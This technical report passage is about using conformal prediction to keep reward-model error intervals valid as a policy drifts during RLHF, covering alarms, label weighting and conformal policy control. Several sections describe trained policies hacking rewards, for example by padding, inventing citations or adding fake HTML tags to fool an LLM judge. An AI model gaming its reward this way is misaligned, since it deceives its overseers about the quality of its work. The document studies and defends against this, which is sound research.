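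Qiao and colleagues correct this by keeping a separate working level for each action and dividing each miss by the probability with which the system chose that action. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the product of T, the number of rounds, and the lowest selection probability. If that probability is 1%, 10,000 rounds reduce the error about as much as 100 rounds would if the action were always chosen. Like multicalibration, the method would need a list of the kinds of response that matter if it were applied to reward scores.

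### Choosing the step size

A small step size γ gives steady intervals that react slowly, while a large one gives intervals that react quickly but fluctuate more. For data from a stationary process, Gibbs and Candès bound the mean squared gap between the target and the miss rate at each point in time. If the old errors give the right quantiles, the best γ is √(2Δ), where Δ is the average change in the ideal level from one label to the next. Even when Δ is 0.0001, which makes γ about 0.014, the bound allows a typical gap of 12 percentage points. The data are not stationary while a policy is training, so the formula is only a rough guide.

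The right step size γ depends on how fast the distribution drifts, which is unknown. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) develops a variant that runs several copies of the method with different values of γ and gives more weight to those that have worked best recently. The developer doesn't have to choose one γ in advance, and the effective step size can change during training.

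Other variants update the threshold itself instead of the level:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η_t(err_t − α)

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if errors lie between 0 and B and the steps η_t never grow, the average miss rate is within (B + η_1)/(η_T · T) of α. On a scale from 1 to 10, B is 9, so with a constant step of 0.5 rating points, the bound after 1,000 labels is 1.9 percentage points.

However, Angelopoulos and colleagues report that with a constant step, the probability of covering the next label keeps swinging between values near 0 and near 1, even when the data do not drift. With steps that shrink at a suitable rate, such as η_t = η_1/t^0.6, this probability converges to the target, provided the distribution of errors also settles.

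Shrinking steps are risky when the policy changes late in training. A step that starts at 0.5 shrinks to 0.008 after 1,000 labels, and by then the bound exceeds 100 percentage points. If coverage then drops to 78%, raising q by 0.8 points takes more than 800 labels. A constant step of 0.5 would take about 13.

Conformal PID control takes a third approach, based on the PID controllers used in engineering, which react to the present error, the accumulated error and the expected change. The update above handles the present error. A second term corrects more strongly when misses have accumulated, and a third uses a separate model to forecast the next errors. Forecasting helps when errors follow a trend, as they might if the policy's answers grow steadily longer, but not when the policy abruptly finds a new exploit.

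### Labels in batches and with delays

During training, a developer usually gets labels in batches, some time after the policy wrote the responses. Gibbs and Candès left both cases open. For labels that arrive at most d responses late, Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, bound the gap between the average miss rate and α by

B/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T

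Suppose a developer labels 20 responses at each of 100 training steps, and each label takes ten steps to arrive. Then T is 2,000 and d is about 200. With B = 9 and η = 0.5, the first term is 0.9 percentage points and the delay adds 10 percentage points.

Delays also cause overshooting. If coverage has fallen to 78%, about 44 of the 200 pending labels are misses, although the target allows 20. Once they all arrive, they will have raised q by 0.5 · (44 − 20) = 12 points, more than the whole rating scale. The steps therefore need to be smaller when labels are slow, which makes the first term of the bound larger.

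Averaging each batch before updating avoids large jumps, but T is then the number of batches instead of the number of labels. With γ = 0.05, the original update would give no useful bound after ten batches, however many labels each one contained.

Annotators may also be able to handle only a few open requests at a time. Wang and Simeone's method chooses at random which responses to track and makes larger updates to compensate for the labels it never receives. With at most K open requests, the gap shrinks in proportion to (d/T)^(K/(K+1)), or d/T without a limit. If T is 100 times d, these rates are 10% for one request, 2.2% for five and 1% without a limit, ignoring constant factors. A few open requests can therefore do nearly as well as hundreds. Their tests included question answering with delayed labels but no policy training.

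### Choosing which responses to label

A developer may prefer to label suspicious responses, but the miss rate among those will be higher than among all responses. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. The developer gives each response a known probability p of being labelled, selects responses at random with those probabilities, and counts each observed miss as 1/p misses. A miss with p = 0.05 has one chance in 20 of being labelled and counts 20 times if it is, so on average it counts once.

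In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 responses, a filter flags 100. The intervals miss 40% of the flagged responses and 5% of the others, for a total of 85 misses, or 8.5% of the batch. The developer labels each flagged response with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.05.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Labels, on average | 50 | 45 | 95 |
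| Misses among the labels | 20 | 2.25 | 22.25 |
| Misses after weighting | 40 | 45 | 85 |

Without weights, the estimated miss rate would be 22.25/95, or 23%. With weights, the estimate averages 8.5%, the true rate. Its standard error is 3 percentage points, about the same as for 95 labels chosen uniformly. In this example, concentrating labels on the flagged responses gives more information about them but does not improve the estimate of overall coverage.

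The same correction works within adaptive conformal inference. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025) describes a version that leaves the threshold unchanged when no label arrives and otherwise divides the update by the labelling probability p. A response that was unlikely to be labelled can then cause a large jump. With γ = 0.05 and p = 0.05, one miss moves the working level from 0.1 to −0.8, and it takes nine labelled hits at the same p to bring it back. The step size therefore has to shrink along with the labelling probabilities.

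Every response must have a positive probability of being labeled, and the recorded probabilities must match the real ones. If annotators skip answers that are hard to judge, the recorded probabilities are wrong and the estimate is biased. Sometimes the cause of the missing labels is known. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) predicts upper bounds for AI agents whose runs may be cut off before anyone can see whether they would exceed the bound. It divides each observed miss by the probability that the run could continue as far as the bound.

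### What 100 labels can detect

Coverage estimated from a random sample of 100 labels has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the sample reveals only large drops. Suppose the developer acts when at least 16 of the 100 labels fall outside their intervals. If coverage is still 90%, this happens 4% of the time. The rule detects a drop to 80% coverage 87% of the time, but a drop to 87% coverage only about 22% of the time. Detecting the smaller drop four times out of five would take roughly 670 labels.

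The same 100 labels can also supply a new threshold. The developer samples one response from the current policy for each of 100 prompts, has the responses rated, and sets q to the 91st smallest error. This is split conformal prediction with the current policy as the source policy, so it needs no density ratios and guarantees 90% marginal coverage for that checkpoint. The guarantee holds even if earlier labels influenced training, because the new responses come from a policy that is already fixed. The developer must keep the new labels out of the reward model's training data.

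This guarantee is stronger than an average over the run, but it starts to weaken as soon as training resumes. Collecting 100 labels every ten steps would require 1,000 labels over a 100-step run, about 4% of the 25,600 answers in each of Agnihotri and Kapoor's main runs. Collecting all 1,000 before training would reduce the standard deviation of coverage from 3 points to 1, but only for the initial policy, which training soon changes. Pooling the five latest batches is a compromise. The standard deviation is 1.3 points if the policy hardly moved in that time, but the oldest labels come from 40 steps before the newest.

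### A rolling buffer of probability ratios

Two papers from October 2026 present methods that update a calibration as a model learns, though neither method calibrates a reward model during policy training. *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-Level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents CSPO, which calibrates the size of policy updates. Algorithms such as GRPO sample a batch of responses and may update the policy several times on it. To keep a single batch from moving the policy too far, they clip the ratio of each token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. CSPO instead uses one number for each response, the geometric mean of its token ratios.

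It stores these ratios from the last two training steps in a buffer. With α = 0.1 split evenly between the two ends, the next step's clipping limits are the 5% and 95% quantiles of the buffer, extended if necessary to include 1. The limits therefore widen or narrow as the ratios become more or less spread out.

CSPO needs no human labels, because training already computes the ratios. The rewards in the experiments came from checking maths answers and from ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks. With Qwen3-1.7B, CSPO succeeded on 64.1% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 53.1% for the next best method. Its average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 34.1%, compared with 33.4% for a similar method with fixed limits.

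The guarantee is that the share of ratios outside the limits is at most α plus twice the sampling error in the buffer plus twice the drift since the buffer was filled. Yang and colleagues state that this does not imply a limit on KL divergence or an improvement in reward. It also does not show whether a learned reward is accurate.

A developer could keep a similar buffer of reward model errors and use its quantiles as thresholds, but every error requires a label. Filling the buffer with all 256 answers from each of Agnihotri and Kapoor's 100 training steps would mean labelling the entire run, which would make the reward model unnecessary.

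### A judge that learns from escalated cases

*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, a method that calibrates the decision to trust an AI judge or ask a person. CARE accepts the judge's yes-or-no verdict when the judge's confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a human reviewer. The reviewer's verdict becomes the final decision and also a label. CARE uses these labels to learn where the judge tends to disagree with people, correct the judge's later verdicts and recompute the threshold. It weights past cases because it did not select them uniformly.

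The guarantee keeps the error rate of the final decision below a chosen limit at every step, which is stronger than limiting the average over time. The proof allows the judge to change but assumes that all cases are drawn independently from one distribution and that the human verdicts are correct. Policy training violates the first assumption by changing the distribution, and persuasive wrong answers can violate the second by misleading the people who give the verdicts.

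Zhang and colleagues tested eight detectors with a 5% error limit on HateBench, a set of AI-written texts that people labelled as hateful or not. Depending on the detector, CARE sent 16% to 30% of the texts to people, and the final error rates averaged 3.7% to 5.3%, so at least one detector slightly exceeded the limit. With the Perspective detector, the share sent to people fell from 41% of the first 500 texts to 17% of the last 500. Over the whole stream it was 21.5%, compared with 54.0% for a method that calibrates the threshold without correcting the judge.

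The limit applies to the error rate across human and automatic decisions together, and human decisions count as error-free. With Perspective, the overall error rate of 3.7% means that 4.7% of the automatic verdicts were wrong. If people handled half of all cases, a 5% limit would allow 10% of the automatic verdicts to be wrong. CARE would also be expensive as a source of rewards, because a run with 25,600 answers would need about 5,500 human verdicts if people judged 21.5% of them.

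Its way of collecting labels would be a problem under policy drift. The theory includes a separate random selection of cases for review, but in the experiments Zhang and colleagues used the confidence threshold both to accept verdicts and to choose cases for review. If the policy learns to write answers that the judge confidently overrates, the system may accept them all and never get a label that exposes the mistake. Sending a small random share of confident verdicts to people for review would prevent this, and inverse-probability weighting could then correct for their low chance of being selected.

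### Conformal martingales as alarms

Testing coverage repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If the test at each checkpoint has a 4% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent tests have a 56% chance of at least one. Conformal martingales let the developer test after every label while limiting the probability of a false alarm over the whole run.

Each newly labelled response gets a p-value, which is the share of errors, including its own, that are at least as large as its own. If old and new responses are exchangeable, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, apart from rounding. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that p-values will be small. For example, a p-value of at most 0.1 multiplies the stake by 2.2, and any other multiplies it by 0.867. The bet is fair under exchangeability because the expected multiplier is 0.1 · 2.2 + 0.9 · 0.867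 ≈ 1.

Ville's inequality implies that the stake in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so an alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of going off falsely, however long training lasts. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the p-values are independent only if the developer adds each new response to the comparison set for the next one. If the developer keeps comparing new responses with the same 99 errors, an unlucky calibration set can eventually cause a false alarm.

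The stake grows faster when the drift is larger. If coverage has fallen to 78%, so that 22% of the p-values are at most 0.1, the stake takes about 75 labels on average to reach 100 at these odds. If coverage has fallen only to 87%, it takes about 1,000 labels even at the best possible odds. Real alarms take longer because the developer doesn't know the drift in advance and the new errors gradually enter the comparison set.

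An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm while the intervals are still valid, because it detects any change in the errors, including an improvement. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces such alarms by weighting the old errors with estimated density ratios. An alarm is then evidence that the ratios are inaccurate or that the distribution of labels for a given input has changed. A second martingale, computed only from the inputs, determines when reweighting begins. If both martingales grow large, the likely cause is a covariate shift too severe for the weights to correct. If only the weighted one does, the labels for given inputs have probably changed.

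On medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues created a shift towards cases that were easier to predict. Coverage stayed above the target. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one adapted and did not. When they changed the labels instead, the weighted martingale needed 116 to 190 labelled points on average to detect the change, depending on the dataset. A sequential test of the miss rate with the same limit on false alarms needed 537 to 803.

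These data were tables and images, and Prinster and colleagues leave language models to future work. Density ratios are much harder to estimate for text, so during policy training the weighted alarm might often go off only because the ratios are wrong. The theory also requires that the next labelled response not depend on the order of the earlier ones, a condition they added in a correction. Labels used only for monitoring satisfy this condition if they do not affect how the policy changes. Labels that also update the reward model may violate it, because the order of training examples can affect the policy.

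### After an alarm

An alarm shows that something has changed but not how to fix it. The labels that triggered it contain more misses than usual, or it would not have gone off then, so a threshold based on them would tend to be too wide. A new random sample from the current policy avoids this bias and helps identify the problem.

| What the new labels show | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
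| Coverage is still on target | The responses changed harmlessly | Restart the alarm |
| Errors have grown for all kinds of response, but the ranking is as good as before | The threshold is out of date | Compute a new threshold |
| Misses are concentrated in a kind of response that was rare in the calibration set | The calibration set is unrepresentative | Collect calibration responses of that kind and give them their own threshold |
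| The reward model ranks good and bad responses poorly | The reward model lacks the necessary information | Retrain the reward model |
| Annotators now rate old responses differently | The standard has changed | Collect new labels under the new standard |

Checking whether the labelling standard has changed requires relabelling some of the old calibration responses. Without that, a changed standard can look exactly like a reward model that has become worse.

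Setting a new threshold takes the least work, and it always restores marginal coverage for the current policy. But if the reward model's scores no longer separate good responses from bad ones, the intervals may be valid but so wide that they all overlap. Further training on these scores rewards the policy for the reward model's mistakes. Neither a new threshold nor a refit on 100 labels can correct those mistakes.

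Retraining needs more labels, which the developer has to divide between training and calibration. The developer can reuse the old calibration responses if they were never used for training, but must recompute their errors with the new reward model. Because these responses come from the source policy, at least 100 new labels on responses from the current policy should also go to calibration.

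## Limiting policy drift so that the guarantee holds

A developer can limit how far the policy moves, so that the old intervals stay valid enough, instead of repairing them with new labels afterwards. One way is to use reweighted calibration data to estimate the intervals' miss rate under several candidate policies, then keep the most optimised policy with an acceptable estimate. But each estimate is valid only for a policy fixed in advance, and choosing among policies by their estimates favours those whose miss rate has been underestimated.

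### Selection by estimated risk

Suppose ten candidate policies all have a true miss rate of 15%, and the developer accepts any policy whose estimated miss rate is 10% or less. With 100 independent labels per candidate, each has about a 10% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. Prinster and colleagues connect this bias with the optimizer's curse from decision analysis. Among many options, the one with the best estimate is probably worse than its estimate suggests, even if the estimates are right on average.

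Policy training searches a far wider range of responses than choosing among ten candidates does. If the reward includes a penalty for wide intervals, training optimises the penalised score and so will favour responses whose intervals are wrongly narrow. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the reward is either the predicted rating or the lower end of the interval. The shares after training assume exact optimisation with a KL coefficient of 0.25.

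| | Plain | Padded | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Interval | 6 to 8 | 5 to 10 | 7 to 9 |
| True rating | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Share before training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Share after training on the prediction | 14% | 77% | 9% |
| Share after training on the lower end | 62% | 0.1% | 38% |

The penalty almost eliminates padding, because the reward model's confidence in padded answers is rightly low. It also makes invented citations four times as common as without it. The average true rating falls from 6.8 before training to 5.9 with the penalty and to 5.2 without it. Coverage falls from 99% to 62% with the penalty and to 91% without it.

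Pan and colleagues use interval width to shrink advantages instead of subtracting the width from the reward, but invented citations would keep almost their full influence under this method too. Lee and colleagues object that the method does not correct its intervals for policy drift. Lee and colleagues' method does, but it then uses the corrected intervals to choose the next policy, and the intervals are not guaranteed to be valid for that policy.

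### Conformal policy control

Prinster and colleagues' method, conformal policy control, makes the choice of policy part of the calibration. It starts from a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is already at most α, and an optimised policy π₁, which the developer can train in any way. The loss might be 1 for a response that breaks a rule and 0 for any other. The method limits the optimised policy to c times the safe policy's probability for each response:

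π_c(y) = min(π₁(y), c · π₀(y)) / ψ

Here ψ is the sum of the numerators, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Prinster and colleagues write β for the cap, but this report uses c because β already stands for the KL coefficient.) A very small c gives the safe policy, and a very large c gives the optimised policy. Dividing by ψ also means the final density ratio can reach c/ψ, which is larger than c.

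The developer finds c and uses it as follows:

1. Sample responses from the safe policy and label the loss of each.
2. Start with a small c and weight each labelled response by π_c(y)/π₀(y).
3. Add an imaginary new response with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, then compute the weighted average loss.
4. Raise c until this average exceeds α, and keep the last value that passed.
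5. To write a response, draw one from the optimised policy and accept it with probability min(1, c · π₀(y)/π₁(y)). After a rejection, draw again.

In Dandapanthula and colleagues' toy model, training raised the share of bad outputs from 1% to 60%. To limit it to 5%, the developer would need c ≈ 2.1. This lowers the probability of bad outputs from 0.60 to 0.021 and leaves that of good outputs at 0.40, so their sum, ψ, is 0.421. After dividing by ψ, bad outputs make up 5% of the total, which is five times their share under the safe policy and matches c/ψ.

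The imaginary response protects against a calibration set with no bad outputs, which happens in 37% of sets of 100. The weighted loss of the labelled outputs is then zero for every c, so without the imaginary response the search would accept the optimised policy, even though 60% of its outputs are bad. With the imaginary response, the search still stops at a c of about 2.1.

The search tries values of c in increasing order because the loss may not always rise with c. Raising the cap might let in harmful responses first and dilute them with harmless ones later. Ordinary conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from coverage to other losses, assumes that the loss moves in only one direction as the cap rises, and can fail otherwise. Stopping at the first failure also prevents the developer from picking a much larger cap whose estimated loss is low by chance.

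### What the theorem covers

For losses between 0 and 1, Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε

where ε measures how unstable the search is. It is the average relative change in c when one calibration example replaces another. In the toy model, a set of 100 outputs with one bad output gives a cap of about 1.05, half the cap from a set with none. Measured against the smaller value, that is a change of 100%. If one replacement in ten had this effect, ε would be 0.1 and the bound would be 14.5% for a target of 5%. A larger calibration set reduces the influence of each label.

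The proof also requires the policy to change smoothly with c. Clipping ensures this, since a 10% change in c changes the probability of any response by a factor of at most 1.1. The developer therefore doesn't have to assume anything about how the loss varies between responses.

The other assumptions are more demanding:

- The safe policy's true average loss must be at most α.
- The developer must be able to compute the probability of a response under both policies, and each policy must be able to produce every response that the other can.
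- The distribution of prompts must stay the same.

Even then, the guarantee is only marginal.

The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are impossible to compute after several rounds because they involve every possible order of the data. Prinster and colleagues treat the earlier data as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies, and estimate the largest weight from a sample of responses. The theorem does not cover these approximations, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

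In a first round with a single prompt, neither approximation is needed. All the calibration responses come from the safe policy, ψ cancels when the weights are normalised, and the largest weight before division by ψ is at most c.

### Active learning and sequence design

In Prinster and colleagues' active learning experiment, a model chose which examples to learn from in datasets on robot arms, airfoils and medical care. It started with 48 records and chose ten more, one at a time, favouring those it was most uncertain about. The researchers had marked some records as infeasible, mostly unusual ones, which this selection rule also tends to favour. With α = 0.2, the method kept the rate of infeasible choices at the target on all three datasets. In some cases the model's test error was lower than without control.

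The second experiment imitated the design of biological molecules. Pythia, a language model with 14 million parameters, generated sequences of 32 tokens. A sequence scored higher the more fully it matched certain patterns, and was infeasible if it contained a forbidden pair of neighbouring tokens. Prinster and colleagues fine-tuned the safe policy on improvements found by a genetic algorithm, then optimised it over 20 rounds of DPO. They chose DPO because earlier work had found that it produces many infeasible sequences.

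Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. Conformal policy control kept the share within the chosen limits while scores improved. With limits above 60%, the policy did slightly better than without control, probably because it wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences. Limits this loose would be useless for most safety purposes, but the result shows that control doesn't have to reduce performance.

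These conditions were favourable because the losses came from known rules rather than human judgement, and density ratios vary much less over 32 tokens than over 1,000. Prinster and colleagues also tested language model answers to medical questions, but they removed doubtful claims from fixed answers without changing a policy. None of their experiments controls a reward model's error in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

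### Applying the method to a reward model

The method could control a reward model's error if the loss were 1 when a response's true rating falls outside the model's interval and 0 otherwise. The average loss would then be the miss rate, so the theorem would limit the miss rate of the clipped policy. This use of the method follows from the theorem but is untested.

The developer would first have to set intervals that are wider than the target requires. If α is 10% and the intervals cover exactly 90% of the safe policy's responses, any drift that lowers coverage breaks the guarantee. Suppose instead that they cover 98% of plain answers and 82% of padded ones. If the safe policy gives five plain answers for every padded one, its coverage is about 95%.

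If the optimised policy pads 90% of its answers, its coverage is only 84%. With a large calibration set, the search would stop at c = 0.6, where half the answers are padded and coverage is 90%. ψ is then 0.2, so the developer would accept one in five draws from the optimised policy, and the largest density ratio would be 3.

The method needs ratings of the safe policy's responses, ideally one response per prompt, but it does not need ratings of the optimised policy's responses. Comparisons between responses would not be enough. The developer must keep the ratings out of training, as with any calibration set, and must not use them to set the width of the intervals. A developer who worries only about overrated responses could count a miss only when the true rating is below the interval.

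With many prompts, each prompt has its own ψ, because the two policies may produce similar answers to one prompt and very different answers to another. The correct weight for a calibration response is its capped ratio divided by its prompt's ψ. The developer can estimate ψ without labels by sampling more responses to that prompt. But the largest possible weight depends on the prompt where the policies overlap least, and it could be very large.

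Calibrating once, after training, would be simplest. Each update during training changes the optimised policy, so a developer who calibrated during training would have to search for c again after every update. If the developer reused the same labels for each search, they would also need the approximate weights, because the earlier choices of c already depend on those labels.

### The cost of rejection sampling

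The developer needs an average of 1/ψ draws from the optimised policy to get one accepted response, or c/ψ draws from the safe policy. At c = 1 these averages are equal, and ψ is 1 minus the total variation distance between the policies. The table gives the average number of draws at this cap if log ratios follow the normal model used earlier for text.

| KL divergence between the two policies (nats) | Draws per accepted response | Guaranteed effective sample size from 1,000 labels |
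|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 480 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 114 |
| 10 | 39 | 25 |
| 20 | 640 | 2 |

A smaller cap reduces the compute needed to draw from the safe policy, but keeps the result closer to that policy. Prinster and colleagues also suggest drawing from a mixture of the two policies, or using a Markov chain method that needs no global limit on the ratio but is only approximate.

Extra draws slow training substantially because generation takes most of the time. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report a maths experiment in which generating the answers for one step took 7.4 seconds and a standard policy update took 0.06 seconds. At 8.8 draws per response, such a run would take almost nine times as long.

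### Ratio limits and KL limits

A limit on the density ratio is stronger than a limit on the KL divergence. If the ratio never exceeds B, the KL divergence is at most log B, because the average log ratio cannot exceed the largest one. The effective sample size from N labels is also at least about N/B, because the weights average 1 and so their average square is at most B. A limit of 16 therefore keeps the KL divergence below 2.8 nats and the effective sample size at or above about one sixteenth of the number of labels.

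The KL divergence is an average, so a limit on it still permits rare responses with enormous ratios. Suppose training raises the probability of an exploit from one in a billion to 10% and leaves the relative frequencies of all other responses unchanged. The KL divergence is then about 1.8 nats, the same as for best-of-16 selection. But best-of-16 ratios never exceed 16, while the exploit's ratio is 100 million. The calibration set would almost certainly not contain the exploit, so coverage could fall by 10 percentage points without the calibration data showing it.

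A KL penalty limits the ratio only if training reaches the exact optimum and the rewards are bounded. For rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio at the optimum is at most exp(1/β), so keeping it below 16 requires a β of at least 0.36. At β = 0.04, the limit is about 70 billion. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In conformal policy control, the developer chooses α, the acceptable loss, instead of β.

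Trust region methods limit how far each update can move the policy. PPO and GRPO do something similar by clipping token ratios within each batch. Yang and colleagues point out that clipping controls the training objective, whereas conformal policy control is meant to control the loss in deployment. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's ratio further but doesn't keep the ratio within the limits. Token ratios also multiply, so a ratio of 1.3 on each of 100 tokens gives a ratio of about 250 billion for the whole response. The policy can also move again with every new batch.

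Drift accumulates when the developer periodically makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. If each round reaches the exact optimum, it multiplies a response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β). After i rounds, the policy is the same as after one round with a penalty coefficient of β/i.

Moving the reference during training raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1% in a summarization experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, with a larger reward model as the judge. Weakening the penalty while keeping the reference fixed did not do as well, so they attribute the gain to the course of training rather than to the extra drift. A developer who moves the reference still has to account for all the drift since the calibration responses were generated, not only since the last reset.

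### Whether KL penalties prevent reward hacking

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports a test in which Llama-3.1-8B was trained with a judge that scores without reasoning. Reward hacking, as measured by the larger judge gpt-oss-120b, was similar at KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier result, but the test covers only one policy and one training judge.

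Ackermann and colleagues found a large benefit in one case. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems, with rewards from either a program that checked answers or an LLM judge that saw the reference answer. They compared the KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which penalises large policy gradients to steer training towards policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly.

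| Reward and policy size | Accuracy before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| LLM judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| LLM judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, policies learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty kept the larger policy from collapsing, but it reduced the smaller one's accuracy when a program checked the answers. Ackermann and colleagues note that several recent projects have dropped the KL penalty when using rewards based on fixed rules. Gradient regularisation did best in all four cases, though the results for the larger policy come from single runs. Gradient regularisation sets no limit on policy drift, so it provides no coverage guarantee.

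How much a KL penalty helps also depends on the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) finds that the penalty helps greatly with an ordinary reward model but is unnecessary with one fine-tuned to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses.

A strong KL penalty can do harm if the starting policy is worse than the one training would otherwise reach. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a strong penalty made reward hacking less common. Raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 removed this benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty pulled the policy back towards the base model's mix of correct answers and hacks.

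A developer could combine the two kinds of limit, because conformal policy control works with any optimised policy, including one trained with a KL penalty. In the normal model with c = 1, a penalty that reduced the final KL divergence from 20 nats to 5 would reduce rejection sampling from 640 draws per response to about nine.
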